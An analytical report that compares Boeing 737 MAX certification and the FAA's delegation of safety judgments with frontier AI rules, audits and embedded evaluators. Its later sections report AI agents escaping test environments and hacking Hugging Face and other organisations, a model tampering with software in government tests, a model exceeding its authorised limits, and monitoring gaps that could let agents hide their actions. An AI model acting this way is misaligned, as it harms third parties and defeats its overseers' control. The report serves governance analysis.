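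The accident also tested a 2020 reform, Congress's decision to make safety management systems compulsory. Boeing already had a voluntary one. The FAA had accepted it, and the agency's adviser thought Boeing had done well in developing it. Yet none of the 15 production workers and managers interviewed by the NTSB could explain what a safety management system was, and most of the FAA inspectors interviewed had not been trained in it either. Boeing's system was still under development, so this does not prove that such systems fail. But the FAA had judged the company's procedures to be good while the people on the factory floor did not know them, which is what its unions had feared in 2017.

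The evidence of commercial pressure is mixed. In 2022 Boeing hired people with no manufacturing experience to help raise production to its level before the crashes, and the NTSB criticised the company for not assessing the risk. But most workers who mentioned deadline pressure called it an ordinary part of the job, and nobody said a manager had made them do work they were not qualified for.

### How independent Boeing's representatives had become

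Seven weeks after the blowout, a panel of experts published a report on Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review in the 2020 Act, and the panel had been working since early 2023. It did not investigate the blowout. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys, visited six company sites and held more than 250 interviews. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

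The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and everyone else on safety. Employees in several places did not understand the company's safety procedures, which had changed often. The panel also found that Boeing had reorganised the ODA unit so that its members no longer reported to managers responsible for delivering aircraft. This made retaliation harder but still possible, because managers could influence members' pay and the order in which they would be laid off.

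The panel relied largely on employees' statements and Boeing's reporting structure, which were better evidence that retaliation was possible than of how often it happened.

One case suggests that the problem survived the 2020 Act. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Among other things, the agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. This is a single allegation, and unlike the concerns about MCAS in 2016, it reached the FAA.

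### The criminal case

On 7 January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over what it had told the FAA about MCAS. In a deferred prosecution agreement signed at the same time, the department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises, which included a programme to prevent and detect fraud.

The charge concerned only the conduct of two technical pilots who, according to prosecutors, had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. It did not cover the hazard rating or the single sensor. The department also said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

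Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion and the victims' families $500 million. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which prosecutors calculated as the amount Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for MAX pilots.

Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, was the only individual to stand trial. He had written to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how far they had expanded MCAS, and that the company had made him a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022, a jury in Texas acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud.

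An acquittal means only that the jury had a reasonable doubt, but the defence identified a real difficulty with using fraud law to protect a safety floor. A large company can mislead its regulator without any one employee knowing enough to be guilty of fraud. The engineers who knew what MCAS could do did not deal with the FAA's training group, and the pilot who dealt with the group may not have known what the system could do.

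The door plug came off two days before the 2021 agreement was due to expire. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate compliance programme. Boeing disputed this, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor for three years. Many of the families objected that this was too lenient.

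Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal on 5 December 2024. He objected that it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor, and that it required the government to consider diversity in choosing one. The families had wanted him to reject the deal, but the next one was more lenient. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing would pay the second $243.6 million, put another $444.5 million into a fund for the families and spend the $455 million. A compliance consultant would replace the monitor, and Boeing would not have to plead guilty.

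The department argued that the agreement secured immediate benefits and avoided the risk of losing at trial. Forkner's acquittal had shown that a loss was possible. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He disagreed that dismissal served the public interest, but held that he had no legal basis for overruling the prosecutors. Relatives of the victims then asked the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit to revive the case.

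### What each penalty was worth as a deterrent

In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion, including compensation to airlines and the expense of slowing and stopping production. The two criminal penalties together come to $487.2 million, less than 3 per cent of that estimate.

A penalty deters a company if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. Prosecutors put Boeing's gain at $243.6 million, so one can work out how likely each cost had to seem beforehand to cancel it:

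| Cost to Boeing | Amount | Chance needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 100 per cent |
| Both criminal penalties | $487.2 million | 50 per cent |
| All payments under the 2021 agreement | $2.5 billion | About 10 per cent |
| The grounding, on Boeing's 2020 estimate | $18.6 billion | 1.3 per cent |

The first penalty only equaled what Boeing had saved. A company that anticipated such a fine would still expect to profit unless it was certain to be caught. The full 2021 agreement was a stronger deterrent, but some of the airline compensation covered grounding losses that Boeing would have had to pay for anyway, so one cannot simply add the last two rows.

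The grounding was by far the largest threat, and View from the Wing, a travel blog that supports delegation, argues that such losses give Boeing a stronger reason to get safety right than any regulator could. The table partly supports this. A manager who saw even a 2 per cent chance of a grounding should have paid for the simulator training. But one who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would have expected a loss of only $18.6 million, so even the largest deterrent depended on how likely the company thought a grounding was.

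A penalty for misleading the regulator could avoid that weakness if it applied even without a crash, because a company that thought its aircraft safe would still have a reason to be candid. Boeing's prosecution came only after 346 deaths, so it was one more consequence of the accidents. Its penalties also fell on shareholders. The one employee to face a jury was acquitted, and Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of both crashes, paid $1 million in 2022 to settle a securities regulator's claim that he had misled investors.

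The FAA's own fines were smaller still. The $3.1 million it proposed in 2025 is about a quarter of what Moody's had estimated Boeing earned on a single MAX. The agency's control over production was a better tool. In January 2024 it barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month, and in October 2025 it raised the limit to 42. Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production* quotes an FAA statement that the increase followed extensive reviews of the production lines. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the FAA had since lifted some of the caps.

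Based on the Moody's estimate, building four fewer aircraft a month postpones $48 million to $60 million in profit each month, at least 15 times the proposed fine. The limit did not always restrict production, because Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024, when its machinists went on strike. But once Boeing was able to exceed the limit, it had to persuade the FAA that its factory was under control before it could increase production and earn more. The limit therefore ties Boeing's profit to the quality of its work without requiring anyone to prove fraud.

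### Who signs for a finished aircraft

Boeing also wanted back its authority to issue airworthiness certificates, the last approval before a new aircraft goes to an airline. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes the loss of this authority to the 2024 blowout, but the FAA had withdrawn it years earlier:

| Date | Who issued the certificates |
|---|---|
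| 26 November 2019 | The FAA takes over for the 737 MAX, during the grounding |
| 15 February 2022 | The FAA takes over for the 787, because of production defects |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA alternate weekly for some aircraft of both types |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing resumes for all aircraft of both types |

The FAA had therefore certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft itself. In 2020 the agency had promised to review every new MAX individually and in person, but one of its inspectors passed this one with four bolts missing. By then the wall panels hid the place where the bolts should have been. The case is good evidence that taking a check away from the manufacturer does not make the check effective.

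FAA officials had tried to return the authority in August 2023, a month before the plug was opened. The blowout ended that attempt. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria for returning it. Problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. Even if one aircraft in ten had a serious defect, three inspections would find nothing about 73 per cent of the time.

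The FAA prepared its second attempt at delegation more carefully. The FAA (2025) first let Boeing issue certificates every other week, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the weeks between. This was something like an experiment, because the aircraft came from the same factories in the same months and only the people doing the final check changed. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from the two sets of inspectors and returned full authority.

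That is a much better test than three inspections, but the agency released no figures with its decision, and with few defects even a large difference in care could be hard to detect. If each side certified 200 aircraft, and the FAA's staff found serious defects on ten of theirs while Boeing's found them on five, Boeing's staff might be missing half the defects. But two equally careful teams would split 15 defects at least that unevenly about 30 per cent of the time.

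The test is even weaker evidence about rare faults. If one aircraft in 1,000 left the factory with a defect like the missing bolts, there would be a 67 per cent chance that none of the 400 had it. The results could also be similar because both teams missed the same faults, such as any hidden behind a wall panel. And Boeing's representatives knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. View from the Wing takes the result to suggest that direct FAA certification adds no safety, but a comparison of this kind cannot establish that.

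The FAA had a stronger reason for its decision, which was that its inspectors are more useful watching critical stages of assembly and looking for trends. An inspector on the factory floor on 19 September 2023 could have seen the empty bolt holes, which were no longer visible at the end of the line. This reason holds only if the FAA moves the inspectors it frees to that work. It had only five inspectors assigned to 737 production when Boeing built the Alaska aircraft, although it began hiring more after the accident.

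The July 2026 decision gave Boeing no new authority over designs. The unit's general authorisation had never lapsed, and the FAA had renewed it for three years from June 2025. Delegating airworthiness certificates is also safer than delegating approval of a flight control's design, and the FAA had delegated both on the original MAX.

### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA's approval of the last two MAX versions gives some idea of how it now handles designs. It certified the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said its own staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and cockpit alerts. In 2016 it had relied on Boeing's judgment in these areas. Nobody outside the agency has yet published a check of its account.

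Before approving the aircraft, the FAA required changes to the flight-control software and the alerts, and a redesigned system for keeping ice off the engines. The old system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. In 2023 the FAA had told pilots of MAXs already in service to switch it off within five minutes of leaving icing conditions. Boeing had asked for an exemption so that the MAX 7 could enter service with the old system and the same instruction to pilots, but withdrew the request a few weeks after the blowout. Another design that relied on pilots to prevent a dangerous failure had come close to approval.

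The FAA then certified the larger MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Boeing had made nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Ryan (2026), *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Shortly before certifying the plane, the FAA had decided that a software problem affecting automatic navigation in some aborted landings was not a safety concern.

Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) calls the MAX 10 the first commercial model certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, including those on safety assessments and human factors, although the 2022 law had exempted it from the Act's original rule on cockpit alerts. Boeing had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, more than 30 per cent of its outstanding MAX orders. At the profit per aircraft that Moody's once estimated, those orders would earn Boeing roughly $19 billion to $23 billion, which helps to explain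 why it lobbied so hard for the exemption.

In June 2026, between these reviews and their approvals, the FAA also proposed changes to speed up certification. The MAX 7's long wait supports the proposal, since a slow process keeps safer designs out of service as well as dangerous ones. But Boeing spent part of that wait correcting the engine ice protection, and a faster process would have been no better if it had approved the old system.

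The MAX 10's approval also set the dates for the two safety features Congress required in exchange for the exemption. Newly certificated 737s must have them from October 2027, and existing MAXs by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

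## Who makes the safety judgments under AI rules

No American authority has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it, unlike the MAX 7, which airlines could not fly until the FAA approved it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. The laws and the accord leave most technical judgments to the developer. Boeing's ODA representatives nominally acted for the FAA, but a developer's safety staff work only for their employer.

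### Four questions about each set of rules

The danger threshold in this table is the level of risk or capability at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop.

| Rules | Who sets the danger threshold | Who runs the tests | Who decides whether a model has reached it | What the authority sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer, but the Commission can investigate and order changes | A report on each model, serious incidents, and whatever the Commission demands |
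| California, SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The developer | Published documents, summaries of some risk assessments, incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, unless the state makes rules on this | The developer | The developer | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | The developer | The developer | The developer, with an auditor checking compliance | Much the same as New York, plus audit results |
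| White House accord | Each company | The company and an outside evaluator | The company, overseen by its board | Nothing that the accord requires |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the code of practice of July 2025. Under the code, developers define their own levels of risk, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and send their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

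Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is the only authority in the table with an express power to test a model itself. It will need staff who understand what they are testing, which the FAA lacked with MCAS.

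The American state laws define the harm that developers must avoid and leave them to decide which test results would signal it. California's law defines a catastrophic risk, according to a state Assembly committee analysis, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to outcomes such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The state receives only a summary of those assessments, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill.

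SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Boeing's engineers could probably have claimed such an exemption for their belief that pilots would cope with MCAS.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds the Act's requirements for frameworks and reports identical to California's. The main difference is a new office in New York's financial regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this office can make rules. It might use that power to specify how developers should test their models, but the Act doesn't require it to.

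Under the White House accord, each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or testing method. A June 2026 executive order had asked developers to give the government access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. That arrangement is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

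### What an auditor can check

Illinois goes furthest among the states. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor gets access to all necessary materials.

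According to Wilson Sonsini, the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. It should therefore catch a developer that skips a test it had promised to run, but it is less likely to catch a lenient threshold. For example, two developers might each try their models on 100 hacking tasks. One framework might call for extra safeguards when a model solves 50 tasks, and the other when it solves 20. A model that solves 40 would need the safeguards only at the second company, even though both companies would have followed their frameworks.

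How a developer runs the test can matter just as much. If a model has a 15 per cent chance of solving each task per attempt, it will solve about 15 of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each, which is below both limits. With five independent attempts at each, it will solve about 56, which is above both. Someone has to decide how many attempts a real attacker would make, and the test result depends on that assumption, just as Boeing's safety assessment depended on its assumption about how fast a pilot would react.

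Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern auditors. SB 813, in its original form, would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models. If several bodies competed for developers' business, the most lenient might attract the most customers. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

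DLA Piper describes a bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Auditors would then have reason to worry about losing their licence as well as their client. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026.

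The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, changed more in the autumn than any other federal proposal. It would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk reporting, audits and incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline on 19 November that would allow stricter state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author had not yet agreed. Trahan's outline would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

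### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI assesses its models under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

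OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated "High", and also during development for one rated "Critical", the next level up. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the main tests and judged whether the model had reached the threshold.

On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the rating, its first at that level. It limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

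Here a developer judging its own product chose the more severe category, which brought extra work and restrictions. Boeing did the opposite with MCAS. But the circumstances made a lower rating hard to defend, because in July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because a severe rating shows customers that a model is powerful, it may also do a developer less commercial harm than a "catastrophic" rating would do a manufacturer of flight controls.

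Outsiders could check some of these safety judgments. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model tampered with software that others would install, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is about 97 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for the older model.

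That is strong evidence that Astra was dangerous without its filters, but it doesn't settle whether Astra met OpenAI's definition. The first part of the definition concerns real, well-defended systems, and an outsider could not lawfully attack many of those. Ordinary users could not reproduce the tests either, because their version refuses the requests. If OpenAI had rated the model High, the British result would have cast doubt on the decision, but no US rule would have required the company to change it.

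### Which incidents a developer has to report

Authorities can learn that a rating was mistaken from later incidents, if the developer has to report them. New York's definition of a critical safety incident, set out in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, is nearly the same as California's. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

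The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so under that definition a duty to report would probably depend on the part about deception. The agents were in a hacking test, which is arguably different from a deception test. The developer would be the first to judge whether their behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A 72-hour deadline is better than a 15-day one, but neither applies until the company decides it has something to report.

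In this case OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's unfair competition law, both much older than SB 53. OpenAI's spokesman replied that Bonta was singling out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

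Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about them. His complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes the response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, California, which has the country's oldest frontier AI law, still had to rely largely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

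### Promises that depend on rivals

The developers' own policies are stricter than the laws in places, but the companies can rewrite those policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

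Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed this policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

In the example of manufacturers A and B, a firm did worst when it took care and its rival did not. Both policies let the developer avoid that position. They are unusually direct evidence that rivalry affects safety commitments, because the companies wrote rivalry into the commitments. A defender of the policies could argue that a careful developer that falls behind loses influence over the field, so an unconditional pause might leave the most advanced models to the least careful company.

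What the two companies did later in 2026 points the other way:

- OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, a decision that Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked to the escape of an unreleased model. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.
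- OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after one of them gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of that pause.
- OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

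A company that cared only about keeping up would have done none of this. But the training pauses were short and came after embarrassing incidents, when the expected losses from continuing were much easier to see. Boeing, too, supported grounding the MAX once it had evidence connecting the two crashes. The promise Anthropic dropped concerned a harder case, in which a developer stops because its safeguards are inadequate, before anything has gone wrong.

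The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product based on its internal tests. But OpenAI had just spent a summer explaining what its agents had done, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have made the same choice a year earlier.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume training. It did so on 1 October, after having teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems and fixing the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October.

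### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this and spoke of "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the reasons for such access. Outside evaluators have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release, but a model can do serious harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot examine by testing only the model.

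Apollo sells this kind of work and so has a financial interest in the argument, but the argument fits the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI's research environment. It also fits the MAX, because the FAA's certification engineers worked from documents that predated the MCAS redesign.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord. The terms differ considerably:

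| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with OpenAI approving which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
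| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms come from the assessors' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from a critical review by the blogger Zvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Zvi welcomed the programme but judged it well short of Altman's pledge.

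The restrictions on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says nobody gets access to the company's internal messages. In the MAX case, the most revealing evidence was in internal messages, which investigators read only after the crashes.

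Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A company does have legitimate secrets to protect, including models that could be dangerous if stolen.

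Apollo negotiated some protection for its reporting. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but not merely unfavourable findings. If Apollo learns something from an employee and cannot verify it independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know where the gaps were, whereas the FAA did not know what information it lacked about MCAS.

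Zvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The Illinois audits are meant to do something close to that, but not until 2028. Transluce and OpenAI hope to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

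## What writers on AI take from the case, and where the comparison fails

Writers on AI cited the 737 MAX to argue for outside assessors years before OpenAI let any in. Most think Boeing had too much control over the approval of its own aircraft. Some want AI regulators to imitate the FAA, while others treat it as a warning.

### What they propose

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) use the MAX to argue against self-regulation. Under their plan, a government decides what AI developers must achieve and licenses private regulators, which compete to supervise them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators. For aviation, they imagine a manufacturer spinning off a safety company that answers to the FAA. The company's goal might be to guarantee that a new aircraft is safe and that typical pilots can learn to fly it within a day.

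The company's staff would no longer take orders from managers who wanted quick approval, and testing typical pilots might have exposed Boeing's assumption about reaction times. But a one-day limit on training is close to the 16-hour maximum that Boeing's managers had set for the MAX. If a government writes an industry's cost target into a safety goal, a private regulator that depends on the industry's fees has a reason to conclude that the target can be met.

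Clark and Hadfield know that private regulators can fail, and discuss credit-rating agencies at length. In the 1970s these agencies stopped charging investors and began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Enron kept a high rating until it went bankrupt. After errors damaged S&P's reputation, it recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Clark and Hadfield conclude that the government must be able to withdraw a private regulator's licence and stop a few firms from dominating the market.

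In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes optional private certification for AI developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This is a weak safety floor because a developer could decline certification, accept the legal risk and still get to market first.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with access to a developer's confidential information, and for a publicly backed body to audit those auditors. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including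 METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The paper also proposes rules that would constrain such organisations, including limits on companies' ability to shop for a friendly auditor.

Other writers start from the FAA's successes. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts its type certification process to the most capable AI models:

1. Before training a model above a size threshold, the developer needs the regulator's permission, which depends on agreed security and safety measures.
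2. During training, the regulator sets the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the regulator checks the results and decides whether, and on what conditions, the developer may release the model.

In June 2026 Amodei also proposed modelling AI regulation on the FAA and giving the regulator power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI had published a weaker plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's plan requires a government centre, CAISI, to evaluate each model before release but does not let CAISI block the release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead.

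*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the aviation model as attractive because it assumes that a design is unsafe until someone demonstrates otherwise, whereas AI practice assumes that a release is acceptable until something goes wrong. That is a fair account of the law, but the burden of proof can shift inside a company. The Boeing engineer who raised the issue of repeated MCAS activation in 2016 in practice had to show that the design broke a rule.

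In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) treat the MAX as a failure to check how software, aircraft and pilots worked together. They reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that consider such interactions, and found that nearly two-thirds proposed or described an audit method without applying it. They ran their searches in November 2024, so the review misses almost two years of work. They also cite an earlier finding that 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI examine the model and only 3 per cent examine the full system.

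Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that organisations can drift into danger while following every procedure. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's engineers saw damage to the shuttle's seals on several flights, and each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. Barkett and colleagues want independent public investigations like the NTSB's, and safety teams that can halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship.

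*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) draws the technical lesson that automated systems need several sensors and must let humans intervene. This is sound advice, and Boeing later made MCAS compare two sensors. The paper also recommends "real-time corrective learning", which the case does not support. MCAS followed fixed rules and had no learning component, and comparing the two sensors would have stopped it.

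### Their facts about Boeing

These writers mostly describe the case correctly in outline, but several details differ from the official record:

| Work | Claim | Official record |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Boeing self-certified 96 per cent of the MAX's parts | Boeing had 79 of the 91 certification items, or 87 per cent, by November 2016 |
| Brundage and colleagues | 39 per cent of representatives perceived undue pressure | 39 per cent of those who answered perceived *potential* undue pressure |
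| *Certified Safe* | The FAA grounded the MAX 9 and halted its production in March 2024 | The FAA grounded it in January and capped MAX production at 38 a month |
| Clark and Hadfield | Audits from 2011 and 2015 made clear that Boeing had little meaningful oversight | Both audits covered several companies and did not isolate the quality of Boeing's oversight |
| Barkett and colleagues | Boeing made MCAS depend on one sensor as it expanded the system | The first version already used one sensor at a time |
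| Barkett and colleagues | FAA managers overruled engineers who questioned the certification process | The two documented cases concerned rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection |

The FAA could have kept to a cap on Boeing's share of the certification work, the remedy suggested by the 96 per cent figure, and still delegated MCAS to Boeing.

*Certified Safe* also calls the FAA's process "remarkably successful", citing two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. Like the Special Committee's figures, that count leaves out both MAX crashes. Anyone who proposes copying the FAA needs to explain how the new regulator would avoid a similar failure.

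In 2016, Boeing removed the requirement that MCAS activate only at a high g-force. Losing a safeguard while improving something else is a good example of drift. But the central idea of Barkett and colleagues' paper, that repeated escapes make a danger look normal, fits MCAS poorly. No airline crew had faced a false activation before October 2018, so there was no series of narrow escapes to misread. Boeing had been wrong about how pilots would respond since its first hazard rating in 2012. The idea fits better after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA and Boeing let the aircraft fly for four months with a known danger.

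Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot prove AI companies are drifting, and that they chose their cases for the quality of the records. They suggest that changes to safety policies would follow new information about risk if companies were learning, and moves by competitors if standards were eroding. By this test, the clauses about rivals that OpenAI and Anthropic added to their policies look like erosion. The training pauses after the incidents of 2026 look more like learning, though a pause is a single decision and can end without a change to the policy.

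### Five remedies against the MAX

Any remedy looks effective if one assumes that the people applying it already know about the danger. A fairer test gives them only what they would have had at the time:

| Remedy | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors with full access | The hazard analysis that Boeing did not update properly in 2016 | The assumption about pilots, which FAA guidance allowed |
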